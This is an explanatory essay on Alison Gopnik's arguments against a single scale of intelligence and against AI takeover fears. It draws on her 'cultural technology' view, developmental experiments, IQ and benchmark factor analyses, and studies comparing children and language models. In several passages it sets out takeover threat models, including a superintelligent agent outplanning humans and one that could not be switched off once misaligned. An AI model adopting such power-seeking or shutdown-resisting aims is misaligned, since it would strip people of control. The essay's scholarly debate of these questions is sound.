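# Alison Gopnik on general intelligence, superintelligence and AI takeover

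## Gopnik's argument and the view it opposes

Alison Gopnik is a developmental psychologist and philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, and a prominent critic of the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) is turning into a superior mind that could take control of the world. She thinks AI may change societies as deeply as print did, but she does not think there is a quantity called intelligence that machines are accumulating. She also thinks stories about a runaway machine mind are a poor guide to what present systems are.

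Gopnik mainly studies how children work out what causes what. In Smithsonian magazine's *Will A.I. Ever Be Smarter Than a Four-Year-Old?*, reprinted from a 2019 book chapter, she describes one of her laboratory's standard tools, the "blicket detector", a box that lights up and plays music when a child puts certain objects on it but not others. After one or two demonstrations, eighteen-month-olds can learn a general rule, such as that the two objects on the box have to match, and apply it to new objects. Gopnik helped originate the "theory theory", which holds that children learn much as scientists do, by building theories of the world and changing them when the evidence contradicts them. She belongs to the Berkeley AI Research group, and her publication list, *Alison Gopnik AI Papers*, includes a visual-analogy test for AI models and a study of agents that learn by trial and error. She was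 also a Wall Street Journal columnist for ten years, according to the economist Tyler Cowen's introduction to *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, an October 2025 interview on Conversations with Tyler.

### One scale, with machines climbing it

The view Gopnik opposes starts from the everyday idea that some people are cleverer than others and that cleverness helps with nearly everything. Psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on other kinds, and they use those correlations to calculate a statistical factor called the g factor. Many have taken it as the mark of general intelligence, a single capacity that underlies performance across very different tasks. If such a capacity exists and a machine can have it, one can ask how much of it a given machine has and how fast the amount is growing.

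Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Companies define it differently. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The same article describes a 2023 proposal from Google DeepMind with six levels, from "No AI" to "Superhuman". The DeepMind researchers graded only what a system can do, not how it does it. Both definitions therefore concern performance, whereas general intelligence is supposed to explain performance.

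Some academics think machines have already reached general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises the case four of them make. People judge one another's intelligence from behaviour and conversation, without looking inside anyone's head, and the four see no reason to judge machines differently.

Superintelligence is further up the same scale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, defines it as a machine better than the best human at every mental task. He told the podcast host Yascha Mounk that if anyone builds one, the most likely outcome is that everybody on the planet dies. That would be an extreme case of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power over humanity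 against its wishes.

Roughly, the view Gopnik opposes holds that a mind far above the human level could outplan humans, much as humans outplan other animals. What happened to people would then depend on that mind's goals. This makes it very important to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to pursue. If the builders got alignment wrong in such a powerful system, they could not count on switching it off and trying again. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others spent years studying such possibilities as hypotheticals. According to *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the release of ChatGPT changed that, because the technical barriers suddenly looked much lower.

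The takeover story also depends on the system being an agent, meaning that it perceives and acts on a changing world, revises its model of that world and pursues goals. A large encyclopaedia contains more than any one person knows, but it is not an agent, so nobody expects it to seize power.

Gopnik rejects the idea of a single scale of intelligence, and she denies that present AI systems are agents. In *How to Raise Your Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 interview in the Los Angeles Review of Books, she describes an intuitive model, held even by very smart people in technology, in which there is a "mysterious substance called intelligence" and whoever has more of it gains power and authority. She says cognitive scientists have found nothing of the kind.

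### Large models as cultural technologies

Gopnik states her alternative most fully in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, a paper written with the political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans and published in *Science* in March 2025. Large models, such as those behind chatbots, are AI models that developers train on vast amounts of human-made text, images or other data. Farrell, Gopnik and their colleagues argue that these models belong in the same category as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and that it is a mistake to see them primarily as intelligent agents.

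A cultural technology is a technology for passing on and reorganising what other people know. Speech came first, then pictures, writing and print, and as the store of information grew, people built libraries, newspapers and internet search to navigate it. Social technologies, in the paper's sense, are institutions such as markets, bureaucracies and elections, which also process information. The authors borrow an example from the economist Friedrich Hayek. A buyer does not need to understand how a good is made or what has gone wrong with its supply, because the price summarises all of that in one number, which people can act on even though it leaves out nearly everything.

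On this account, large models summarize written and pictured culture much as prices summarize the state of an economy. A language model estimates from an enormous body of human text how probable different sequences of words are, and uses those estimates to produce the next word. The result is a compressed and imperfect summary of what people have written. Users can also manipulate this summary in ways that a library catalogue does not allow, such as asking for a simple argument in flowery metaphors or for ornate prose cut down to plain language.

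People contribute more than text to the models. Tens of thousands of workers rate the outputs, developers use the ratings in further training, and users bring their own knowledge to their prompts. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is therefore dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants.

Farrell and colleagues suggest that chatbots seem so much like agents because people find it hard to think clearly about such large information systems and imagine characters instead, just as they talk about markets and states as if these were persons. Stories have always passed on information through invented agents, and Farrell and colleagues describe chatbots as descendants of Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit.

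The paper describes real agents as systems that perceive and act on a changing external world, build new models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and design new goals. The authors see no reason in principle that an artificial system could not do this one day, since human brains do it, and they mention robotics as a field where people are trying to build one. In early 2025 they judged all such systems to be very far from the human capacities, and they held that scaling (giving the same designs more data and computing power) would not turn a large model into an agent.

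The authors distinguish what kind of technology something is from how much it changes, and they do not mean to play down AI. Steam and electricity had large effects on culture without being cultural technologies, while Wikipedia is a cultural technology whose effects may turn out to be limited. Print was a cultural technology and also helped to bring about the Enlightenment and the French Revolution. Gopnik made the same point to Cowen by comparing print with a kitten. A kitten is a genuinely intelligent agent, but adding one to the world probably won't change much, whereas print changed the world radically. Cowen replied a little later that the language model GPT-5 would beat him in an economics test. Gopnik asked him who knows more, he or the Berkeley library. She added that a legal code contains more law than any single lawyer remembers, yet people don't think of the code as a lawyer.

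### The golem and the stone soup

Gopnik often explains the disagreement through two folk tales. One is the Jewish legend of the golem, a creature that someone shapes from clay and brings to life by mystical means. In many versions it ends up beyond its maker's control. Alene Dawson, writing for the John Templeton Foundation, reports that Gopnik told an audience of filmmakers and scientists in Los Angeles that much of what people say about AI resembles this "very ancient story". Gopnik said the modern golem is "a smarter nerd than the smart nerds in Silicon Valley", and that everyone therefore expects it to take over the world.

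In the other tale, travellers arrive in a village and announce that they can make soup from stones alone. The villagers add carrots, onions and then a chicken, making a rich soup to which the stones contribute nothing. The blog post *Involuntary Stone Soup AI* (2025) quotes Gopnik's modern version, in which technology executives tell a village of computer users that their magic algorithm will make AGI from "just gradient descent, next-token prediction, and transformers". (These are a procedure for adjusting a model to reduce its errors, the task of guessing the next piece of text, and the network design behind most large models.) The executives say it will be even better with more data, and the users recall that they have some texts and pictures on the internet. The blogger likes this retelling but objects that the companies took the data without asking, hence "involuntary" in the title.

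The soup in the story is real, and Gopnik stresses that it is richer than anything the villagers had before they pooled their food. Her point is that the villagers' ingredients made it good. Someone who thinks of AI as a golem will ask whether its maker can control it, while someone who thinks of it as the soup is more likely to ask who supplied the ingredients and who owns the pot.

### From the four-year-old to the digital child

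Parts of this view are older than chatbots. *AIs Versus Four-Year-Olds* (2019), Gopnik's chapter in John Brockman's collection *Possible Minds*, is mostly about learning. The AI of the time detected statistical patterns in large data sets, and it needed millions of examples to learn categories that a child can learn from a few. Gopnik concluded that people had little reason to either fear or hope that machines would replace humanity, though she thought they should be scared of AI that controls weapons. She did not yet call AI a cultural technology, but she outlined the stone soup idea. She pointed out that humans have already chosen the cat pictures they post online as good pictures of cats, and that Google Translate works because it draws on millions of human translations. A month later, in *What AI Is Still Far From Figuring Out* (2019), she wrote that neither immortality nor the end of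 the world seemed terribly likely, "at least in the near future".

By September 2023 the contrast had become one between imitation (reproducing what others already know or do) and innovation (finding out something new). In *Rethinking AI*, Jackie Brown reports on a Berkeley lecture that month about what four-year-olds can do and AI can't "(Yet)". The lecture drew on comparisons of children and models that Gopnik made with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy.

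Gopnik's denial of general intelligence became prominent in 2024, when she told Scientific American, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," and called AGI little more than "a very good marketing slogan". When the Los Angeles Review of Books interviewed her and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell that year, Gopnik said humans have always had an alignment problem, because every generation has to bring up children who will live in a different environment and still have the right kinds of goals. She described caregiving as one of the ways people deal with this problem. She offered this as a way of thinking about future AI, but said nobody is yet close to raising AIs as if they were humans.

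The abstract of her 2025 Santa Fe Institute public lecture, *Transmission Versus Truth*, assigns the several intelligences to stages of human life: exploration to childhood, gathering resources to adulthood, and care and passing on culture to old age. It sorts AI along the same lines, describing language models as a means of cultural transmission and suggesting that a different kind of AI, which learns by trial and error and has a built-in motive to explore, could help find the truth. The *Science* paper followed in March.

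The most recent of the main statements is *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, published in The Humanist Review in July 2026. Microsoft AI, a division of a company that builds and sells large models, publishes the magazine. In the article, Gopnik tells the golem and stone soup stories and adds a third about a digital child. The title resembles that of the 2023 lecture without the "yet", although the line beneath it describes the article as explaining what AI "still" can't do.

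In 2019 Gopnik's main complaint was that machines learned much less well than children. By 2025 she was arguing that large models are a different kind of thing from a learner, and that people who expect them to develop as children do have misunderstood them.

### The argument in four claims

Gopnik's argument consists of four claims, and someone could accept some of them and reject others. For example, a person could believe in a single scale of intelligence and still doubt that a chatbot is an agent, or accept that AI agents are coming and doubt that they would want power.

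1. Intelligence is several capacities in tension with one another, so "superintelligence" names no coherent thing. Gopnik's usual example is the tension between exploration, trying uncertain options in order to learn, and exploitation, using the option already known to pay. If getting better at one makes a mind worse at the other, there is no single scale for a machine to climb.

2. Present models imitate, and they do not explore the world as agents do. They recombine what people have already found out. Gopnik has said what would lead her to revise this view: a system that could explore the external world autonomously and change what it thought as a result, as a two-year-old does.

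3. Intelligent systems do not by nature seek maximal power. In the 2024 interview Gopnik said that the more intelligent animals tend to be more cooperative, with stronger social bonds and longer childhoods. She thinks an intelligent system more often tries to keep its surroundings stable enough to survive in. Even a brine shrimp wants only enough food, and has no designs on all the krill in the ocean.

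4. Takeover stories distract from real dangers. Among those dangers Gopnik counts misinformation and the concentration of power in a few companies, and she wants regulation of the kind that societies developed for print and electricity. Farrell and colleagues make the same complaint about AI's enthusiasts as about its prophets of doom, since both groups have promoted the story of the superintelligent agent.

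## Intelligence as several capacities in tension

Gopnik's first claim, that intelligence consists of several capacities in tension, comes from work on how learning changes with age. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (Gopnik, 2020) illustrates the tension with a choice between restaurants. A diner who goes back to an old favourite (exploitation) gets a good meal but learns nothing. Trying a new place (exploration) might mean a worse meal or a better one, but the diner finds out which. In realistically complex environments nobody can compute the ideal balance between the two, so people and programs use rules of thumb, such as occasionally trying something at random or picking the action that will probably teach them most.

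People face the same choice when they look for an explanation. A cautious learner makes small changes to a current theory and keeps the ones that fit the evidence better. Similarly, a climber in fog who always steps uphill will reach the top of the nearest hill and stay there, even if there is a much higher one across the valley. A learner who tries very different theories wastes time on bad ones but sometimes finds a better one than small changes would have reached.

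Simulated annealing, a method from computer science, does both in turn. The program starts with wide random jumps and gradually settles into fine adjustments. In the usual version, it always accepts a change that improves the solution. It accepts a change that worsens the solution by d with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls over time. With d = 1, the program accepts the worse solution about 61% of the time at T = 2 and less than 1% of the time at T = 0.2. The name comes from metalworking, where heating and then cooling a metal gives it a sturdier structure.

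Gopnik proposes that human childhood is the hot phase. It is long and takes a lot of energy. Chimpanzees feed themselves by about seven, while children in forager societies need at least fifteen years, and a four-year-old's brain uses more than 60% of the body's calories at rest, against about 20% in an adult. In return, children get a protected period in which they can try things without having to provide for themselves. Adults then exploit what they learned as children, using focused attention, self-control and long-term planning, all of which young children are bad at. In old age, the third stage in Gopnik's scheme, people care for the young and pass on culture. Humans live some twenty years longer than chimpanzees, and grandmothers are among the carers who make such a long childhood possible.

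### How well the evidence from children holds up

Gopnik, O'Grady, Lucas and colleagues (2017) tested part of this in *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history*. They showed people, from preschoolers to adults, evidence for an unusual causal rule, such as a machine lighting up only when two particular objects sat on it together. They then looked at whether people would accept that rule over the more familiar idea that a single object is enough. Preschoolers did better than school-aged children, who did better than adolescents and adults. The decline was less steady in a social version, where people had to explain someone's behaviour, with preschoolers and adolescents both more flexible than six-year-olds and adults.

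*Capuchin and rhesus monkeys but not humans show cognitive flexibility* reports a similar result across species. Monkeys outperformed humans on a task with a shortcut because many of the humans stuck to the strategy they had first learned. Few people would conclude that the monkeys are more intelligent overall, and the result helps Gopnik's case because the ranking of the species depends on the task.

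The developmental evidence is mixed. *Development of Elective Flexibility and Related Cognitive Functions Across Three Cultures* (2026) cites a "learning trap" experiment by Emily Liquin and Gopnik in which the obvious answer was wrong, and children explored more than adults and understood the situation better. But the paper describes the wider evidence on flexibility and age as conflicting, probably because researchers use such different tasks and populations. *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* (2025) cites studies in which older children explored more broadly and younger ones kept repeating themselves. Young children do seem to beat adults sometimes at finding unlikely answers, but it is less safe to say that exploration simply declines with age.

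### A small example

A case with two levers shows what the tension amounts to. The known lever pays 6 every round. The unknown lever pays 10 every round with probability 0.3, and otherwise pays 2 every round. One pull of the unknown lever brings 4.4 on average, so a player with a single round left should leave it alone. With more rounds, a good lever that the player finds early goes on paying. Trying the unknown lever once and then keeping the better one brings, over n rounds, an average of

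0.3 × 10n + 0.7 × (2 + 6(n − 1)) = 7.2n − 2.8

while staying with the known lever brings 6n.

| Rounds left | Known lever only | Try the unknown once, then keep the better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 12 | 11.6 |
| 3 | 18 | 18.8 |
| 10 | 60 | 69.2 |

Neither "always try the new lever" nor "never try it" is best for every horizon, so a mind limited to one of these policies will do badly for some of them. But a single system can follow the rule "try it if at least three rounds remain", which picks the better policy in every row.

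Copying a program can also make exploration worthwhile. Suppose two copies face identical levers with two rounds left and share what they learn. In the first round, one tries the unknown lever while the other pulls the known one, and in the second, both pull whichever is better. Together they average 4.4 + 6 + 14.4 = 24.8, against 24 if both pull the known lever every time. A single player with two rounds left would do better on average by sticking with the known lever.

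Gopnik accepts much of this. The 2020 paper points out that a single learner can explore first and exploit later within one problem, that honeybees divide the roles between scouts and workers, and that human societies may do the same with shamans and scientists. In the 2025 interview with Conversations with Tyler, Gopnik suggested that science gets to the right answer partly because some scientists hold on to their theories while others follow the new evidence. Childhood has an evolutionary advantage over dividing the roles among individuals because the explorer and the later exploiter are the same individual, which leaves no room for free riders. That advantage matters a great deal to an animal but much less to a company that can run a thousand copies of a model and pool the results.

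Gopnik also makes a stronger version of the claim, which the levers do not capture. She thinks the two kinds of thinking need differently built minds, because focused attention shuts out the stray information that an explorer needs. This seems plausible for one brain at one time, but it is less clear why it should limit a computer system that can contain several differently tuned parts.

### IQ and the g factor

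Cowen challenged Gopnik by asking whether smarter parents, as measured by IQ tests, have smarter children. Gopnik replied that developmental psychologists have a principled reason for not teaching or thinking much about IQ. She compared general intelligence with life, which scientists once expected to be one simple thing but which turned out to involve many processes. In her view, IQ mostly measures how well people do at school, and being good at school is in many respects in tension with being good at exploring. She said that someone with a flatter prior (weaker starting assumptions, and so more readiness to follow new evidence) would probably do worse on an IQ test.

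Cowen objected that openness, one of the five main traits in personality research, rises with IQ. Gopnik answered that personality researchers, too, treat statistical labels as real things, and that IQ has little to do with how children learn. Neither presented data on how well good explorers do on IQ tests, so both could fairly have said they didn't know.

The wider research on IQ challenges Gopnik's view more than that exchange did. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises this research. The correlations behind the g factor have held up since Charles Spearman described them in 1904, and the factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores. When researchers extract it from independently built sets of tests, the results correlate above 0.95. The g factor also predicts education, job performance and health. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) describes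 the theory behind most modern intelligence tests, which divides general intelligence into broad abilities and those into narrow ones. Most psychologists who work on tests do not treat this as a choice between one ability and many.

Abilities that trade off within each person can still be positively correlated across people. People who spend more on housing tend to spend more on cars, because some people have more money, even though a dollar spent on one can't be spent on the other. The same could be true of two mental abilities if brains differ in something that helps both.

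The correlations also do not show what causes them. Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistic from g as a real capacity that explains the scores. Some researchers have identified that capacity with mental speed or a particular brain network. Others think that each test draws on many small processes, some of which any two tests share, or that abilities help one another grow during childhood. If either of the last two explanations is right, the g factor is a sound summary of the scores, but no single capacity produces it. Gopnik could therefore be right that general intelligence, in the sense of one underlying capacity, does not exist, without the g factor being an illusion.

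### The common factor in AI scores

AI models' scores also have a common factor. The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for scoring models) into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which places model capability and benchmark difficulty on a single scale. The index thus assumes that capability has one dimension, and the evidence for that assumption has to come from how well a model's number predicts its scores on the separate benchmarks.

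An AI model's score on one benchmark predicts its scores on others rather well. In Epoch AI's 2025 analysis *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one component accounts for about half the variation in scores, and all the benchmarks count positively towards it. A much weaker second component is higher for models that are good at acting as agents on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the title. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, nearly as high across subjects (0.68) as within them (0.79).

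Part of this is due to progress over time. A 2025 model beats a 2019 model at almost everything, so comparing the two makes any pair of benchmarks look related. When Krakauer corrected for release dates across nineteen models and five benchmarks, the common factor's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. The sample is small, but the factor still explained most of the variation.

Krakauer also looked for trade-offs beneath the common factor. With that factor removed, most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. This is weak support for Gopnik, because arithmetic accounts for nearly all of it. The five benchmarks have almost equal weight in the common factor, so each model's five residual scores must add up to roughly zero. Five equally variable quantities that always sum to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, whether or not any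 abilities compete. Which pairs of benchmarks correlate negatively may still be informative.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI counts the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and this did not also produce exceptional mathematical ability. Gopnik's denial of general intelligence is consistent with the contingent world. But even in that world, developers with enough data and computing power can raise all the scores together.

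In more recent results, the overall index is rising, but models' scores still differ by domain. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher in software engineering, with 167. By November 2026, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, topped the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested these two and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

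A single scale works worst for comparing models with people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI, so no single ranking of difficulty suits both, and it tries four axes of skill instead. Without a shared ranking, it is hard to read from a chart the date when AI reaches "human level".

### Superintelligence without a single scale

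Superintelligence can still be a coherent idea if intelligence is several capacities in tension, because Bostrom's definition compares a machine with humans across domains, which doesn't require an overall score. For example, someone who rates 5 at one skill and 8 at another is neither above nor below someone who rates 7 and 4, but both are below someone who rates 50 and 80, who is better at both skills.

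The tension Gopnik describes would prevent a system from improving at several abilities at once only if a gain in one always meant a loss in another, as happens when resources are fixed. If two abilities compete for ten units of computing, a system can give five to each. With thirty units, it can give fifteen to each, even though the two still compete. More computing will not remove every conflict, since one set of starting assumptions cannot be both weak and strong, but it does allow a system to run several sets side by side.

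The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the best-known reply to this kind of argument in 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He was answering Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, who had argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell agrees that intelligence has many dimensions and that comparing the intelligence of a Go program with that of a search engine is meaningless. But he points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees. Russell calls this "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees, who survive because humans let them.

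The chimpanzee case shows that a species can lose control of its future to another that is not better at everything. It is a weaker guide to which abilities matter. Gopnik regards learning from other people as the human superpower, and could say that humans owe their position more to accumulated culture than to individual cleverness. That would be a fair correction, but not very reassuring, because large models draw on the same culture.

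In *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that if one sibling composes better music and the other writes better novels, there may be no answer to who is smarter. But if one is better at one thing and the other at two thousand, they say, it becomes silly to insist that the two are equally smart. Their argument requires only that AI will surpass humans at skills of immense practical importance. Whether it will is a factual question that the number of dimensions of intelligence does not settle.

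AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* makes a similar case with a joke about "larger-than-human" machines, which would still be large even though height, weight and volume are different measures. A commenter there partly disagrees. The commenter expects AI systems to keep doing some things very badly, however skilled they become, and to run into trouble with those things when they attempt something huge. The commenter still sees a danger, but a stranger one than the usual story of a machine that smoothly solves every problem. Of these critics, only Cowen was replying to Gopnik.

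The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, come closest to a middle position. They reject the linear model common in discussions of AI as firmly as Gopnik does. An overall score depends on how much each kind of task counts, and equally reasonable weightings give very different results. Yet they keep the term general intelligence, using it for how widely a system can succeed across different aims and surroundings. A system can have more or less of it along many dimensions. They expect AI to combine superhuman strengths with odd failures, and they warn that a silly mistake does not show that a system is unintelligent, just as optical illusions do not show that humans are.

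Their argument is a stronger objection to the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. They point out that intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless it can be ordered from less to more. A forecaster who accepts this has to say which abilities will grow and how each will speed up the others. That forecast is harder to make but still possible, since a machine that was good at designing machines could set off such a process while remaining poor at much else.

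## Whether AI systems are agents that would seek power

A machine could be very good at designing other machines and still pose no more threat than a library, if it had no goals and did nothing until someone consulted it. Gopnik's second claim is that current models are like this, in that they imitate and do not explore the world as agents do. Her third is that even a real agent would not naturally seek as much power as possible. The second claim rests partly on experiments, and the models have changed a lot since the first of these.

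### Imitation and innovation in the laboratory

In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) asked children, adults and language models to solve everyday problems without the usual tool. One problem was how to hold a hot cup of coffee without a mug sleeve. The choices were a coffee lid, which people associate with the sleeve but which doesn't help; a plant pot, which looks nothing like a sleeve but would work; and a succulent, which is irrelevant. In an easier version, participants only had to say which object went best with the sleeve. The researchers treated the easier version as a test of imitation, since anyone who knows which things usually occur together can answer it, and the harder one as a test of innovation.

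The 42 children, aged three to seven, matched the objects correctly 88.4% of the time and chose the working substitute 85.2% of the time. The 30 adults scored 84.9% and 95.7%. Five language models (two from OpenAI, an early Claude, Google's FLAN-T5 and BigScience's Bloomz) were almost as good as people at matching but much worse at finding the substitute. The paper gives no scores for individual models. In related work, four-year-olds worked out how a virtual blicket detector operated by experimenting freely with it, while language models given a written account of the same trials struggled to work it out.

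Developers have since replaced all five models, and some later ones, when prompted to reason step by step, have matched adults at choosing odd objects to stand in for missing tools. The paper's rule for interpreting its results now matters more than the results. Yiu and colleagues take a model's success at a task as a sign that imitation is enough to acquire the ability, and its failure as a sign that the ability may require contact with the world. This is a sensible way to use models to study human learning, but it can't show that models innovate, because it treats any ability they acquire as one that imitation can supply.

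*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), which Gopnik co-wrote, describes a newer experiment in which the models chose their own tests. It used a machine and four objects, some of which were "nexioms", a made-up word meant to keep participants from drawing on what they knew about blickets. The machine started either when any nexiom was on it (the "or" rule) or only when all the nexioms were on it together (the "and" rule). Learners tried whatever combinations they liked and then said which objects were nexioms and which rule applied.

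Four objects and two rules allow 2⁵ = 32 explanations. If a single object starts the machine, only 9 of these remain, but if it doesn't, 23 remain (assuming that a machine with no nexioms never starts). Under an "and" rule with two nexioms, no single object starts the machine, so learners have to try combinations and need more tests. The table shows how many learners got both the objects and the rule right.

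| Learner | "And" rule | "Or" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

GPT-5 beat the average adult on the harder rule, and when it succeeded it used about as many tests (10.4 on average, against 11.2). Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models generally stayed below the "top humans", who needed only 8.5 tests, but they chose those six from people with perfect answers, so no model could have been more accurate. However, GPT-5's 24 trials were six arrangements run four times each, which is weaker evidence than 24 separate people would give. One model from 2025 seems to have been at least as good as ordinary adults at a small causal discovery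 task, and most of the other models seem to have been worse.

Another group of adults proposed their own tests but saw the results of someone else's tests. On the "and" rule, 12% of them identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who just watched and 69% of those who explored freely. This supports Gopnik's view that learning depends on acting and seeing what one's own action does. But it doesn't show a difference between people and models, because the models in this experiment also acted and saw the results.

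Some language-model behaviour does look like imitation. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) summarises experiments by GX-Chen and colleagues (2025) in which language-model agents reliably found "or" rules but failed on "and" rules. Adults showed the same bias in the 2017 experiment on age and flexibility, where they could not choose the evidence. One would expect a system that learned from adults' writing to pick up their biases.

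### Cowen's objection about reasoning models

In the October 2025 interview, Cowen objected that the *Science* paper had ignored reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. (The paper mentions them in one sentence, which says that they regularly begin from a dialogue with a user.) Cowen said that these models could prove theorems, and that AI was producing small discoveries almost every day that were not previously on the internet. Gopnik replied that reasoning models work like all the others. People's texts include worked solutions, and a model can find a general pattern in the steps and reproduce it elsewhere, much as a child in a multiplication class applies a formula.

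Cowen then offered a harder case, in which he writes an economics problem that nobody has seen and the model beats most human economists at it. Gopnik asked whether the model would reach a novel insight about economics or only use "the kind of apparatus that you already have". She was sceptical, but said on Conversations with Tyler that nobody knew yet.

The distinction is real, and most human economists spend most of their time applying tools they already have. But Gopnik's account of the training is incomplete. Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and a reward strengthens whatever worked. In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from a program that checks the answer, so a model can get credit for a correct solution that no human would have written. Gopnik also said that the models' objective is to produce what people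 will like, not what is true. That describes training on human ratings much better than training against a checker.

AI systems have since gone far beyond Cowen's economics problem. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies this. Someone who thinks the models imitate people can therefore still point to a possible human source for the method.

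The invariant subspace problem is a harder case. It is a decades-old question about whether a certain kind of operator always maps some smaller space into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that an internal model at Anthropic found a counterexample, and that computer proof checkers accepted a formal version of the argument. The model can't have been summarising the answer, because nobody had solved the problem.

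Gopnik could point out that mathematicians supplied the definitions and techniques that went into the counterexample, but human mathematicians also get most of theirs from other people. If recombining inherited ideas can settle a question that experts had failed to settle for decades, calling it imitation is misleading.

### What would change Gopnik's mind

Proofs meet neither of Gopnik's tests, since both concern the world outside mathematics. She told Cowen she would be impressed if AI systems designed experiments that revealed something about the world that the people around them didn't know. The two-year-old's test, from the talk the John Templeton Foundation reported in 2026, is harder because the system has to explore the "actual external world" by itself and change its mind.

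Cowen said that AI already met the first test in biology. The best 2026 evidence comes from AI research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended research tasks. The model chose the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. It used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts.

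On a fair reading, the first test is now met. This is open to dispute, because people set the tasks, the experiments all ran on computers, and the study measured how efficiently the model experimented rather than whether it found something new to everyone. Models also seem weaker at judging which questions are worth an experiment. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests whether models can pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Human researchers would agree with the benchmark's labels an estimated 77% of the time. Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), in *TASTE*, found that the best model agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

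Software agents meet the second test only partly, if at all. An agent opens files, runs programs, reads the error messages and changes its plan. Whether this counts depends partly on whether a computer network is part of the actual external world. The network is external to the model, but people built it, and much of it consists of text. It also depends on what counts as changing one's mind. Developers usually fix a model's internal settings before they release it. Unlike a two-year-old, who keeps learning, an agent therefore doesn't retain what it learns from one day to the next unless something has stored it in notes or the developer trains the model again.

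Robotics is the natural place to look for a full pass. In *What if AI is not actually intelligent?* (2025), Gopnik told the neuroscientist David Eagleman that robotics was progressing much more slowly than language models and was still very far from doing what every baby does. She gave the example of chess, which programs play superbly, although picking the right pieces out of a jumbled box and setting them up is harder for a machine than playing the game. In October 2025 she still saw a "giant gap" between large models and robotics. The 2026 results above do not close that gap, since none of them required a machine to handle an object.

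But a machine could fail the two-year-old test and still be dangerous. People who seize power do it mostly by planning, persuading and giving orders, and a system that could do these things through a computer could pay people to do physical tasks such as moving chess pieces. The test is a good way to tell whether a machine learns as children do, but a worse way to tell whether it could cause the kind of harm that people worried about takeover fear.

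### Whether an intelligent system would want power

Gopnik bases her third claim on evolution. In *How to Raise Your Artificial Intelligence*, she illustrates homeostasis, the tendency to keep conditions stable enough to survive in, with a brine shrimp that leaves most of the krill alone. She connects cooperation with childhood because larger brains come with longer childhoods, which need more carers.

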